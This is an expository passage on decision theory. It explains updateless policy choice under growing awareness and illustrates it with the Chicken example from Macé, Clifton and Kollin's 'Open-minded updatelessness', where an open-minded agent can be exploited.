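The answer matters for any agent that has to commit to a policy before it knows what will happen. A policy assigns an action to every possible observation, so two actions and three observations allow 2³ = 8 policies. An agent that only conditions can in principle rank all of them beforehand, because it already has a probability for each observation and knows what it would conclude from it. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and keeps to it. An agent whose awareness will grow can't list all the policies, because some observations involve possibilities it hasn't thought of. It may still know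 that such surprises will come, as in Vierø's work on long-term decisions. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, work through a game of Chicken in which the opponent can predict the policy of a driver, Alice. Alice plans never to swerve, expecting the opponent to foresee this and give way. When the opponent drives straight on, it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents never give way, whatever she plans. If such opponents have probability $p$, never swerving is worth $-10p$ to her and swerving when challenged is worth $-1$, so she should have planned to swerve if $p$ is above 1/10. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and crashes into the stubborn opponents. An open-minded agent works out which prior it should have had at the start and follows the best policy for that prior. But an ordinary opponent who foresees this can drive straight on purpose,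 to make Alice think of the stubborn kind and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always avoid both this exploitation and plans that the agent, after becoming more aware, would judge to have been bad from the start. They prefer to accept the exploitation.
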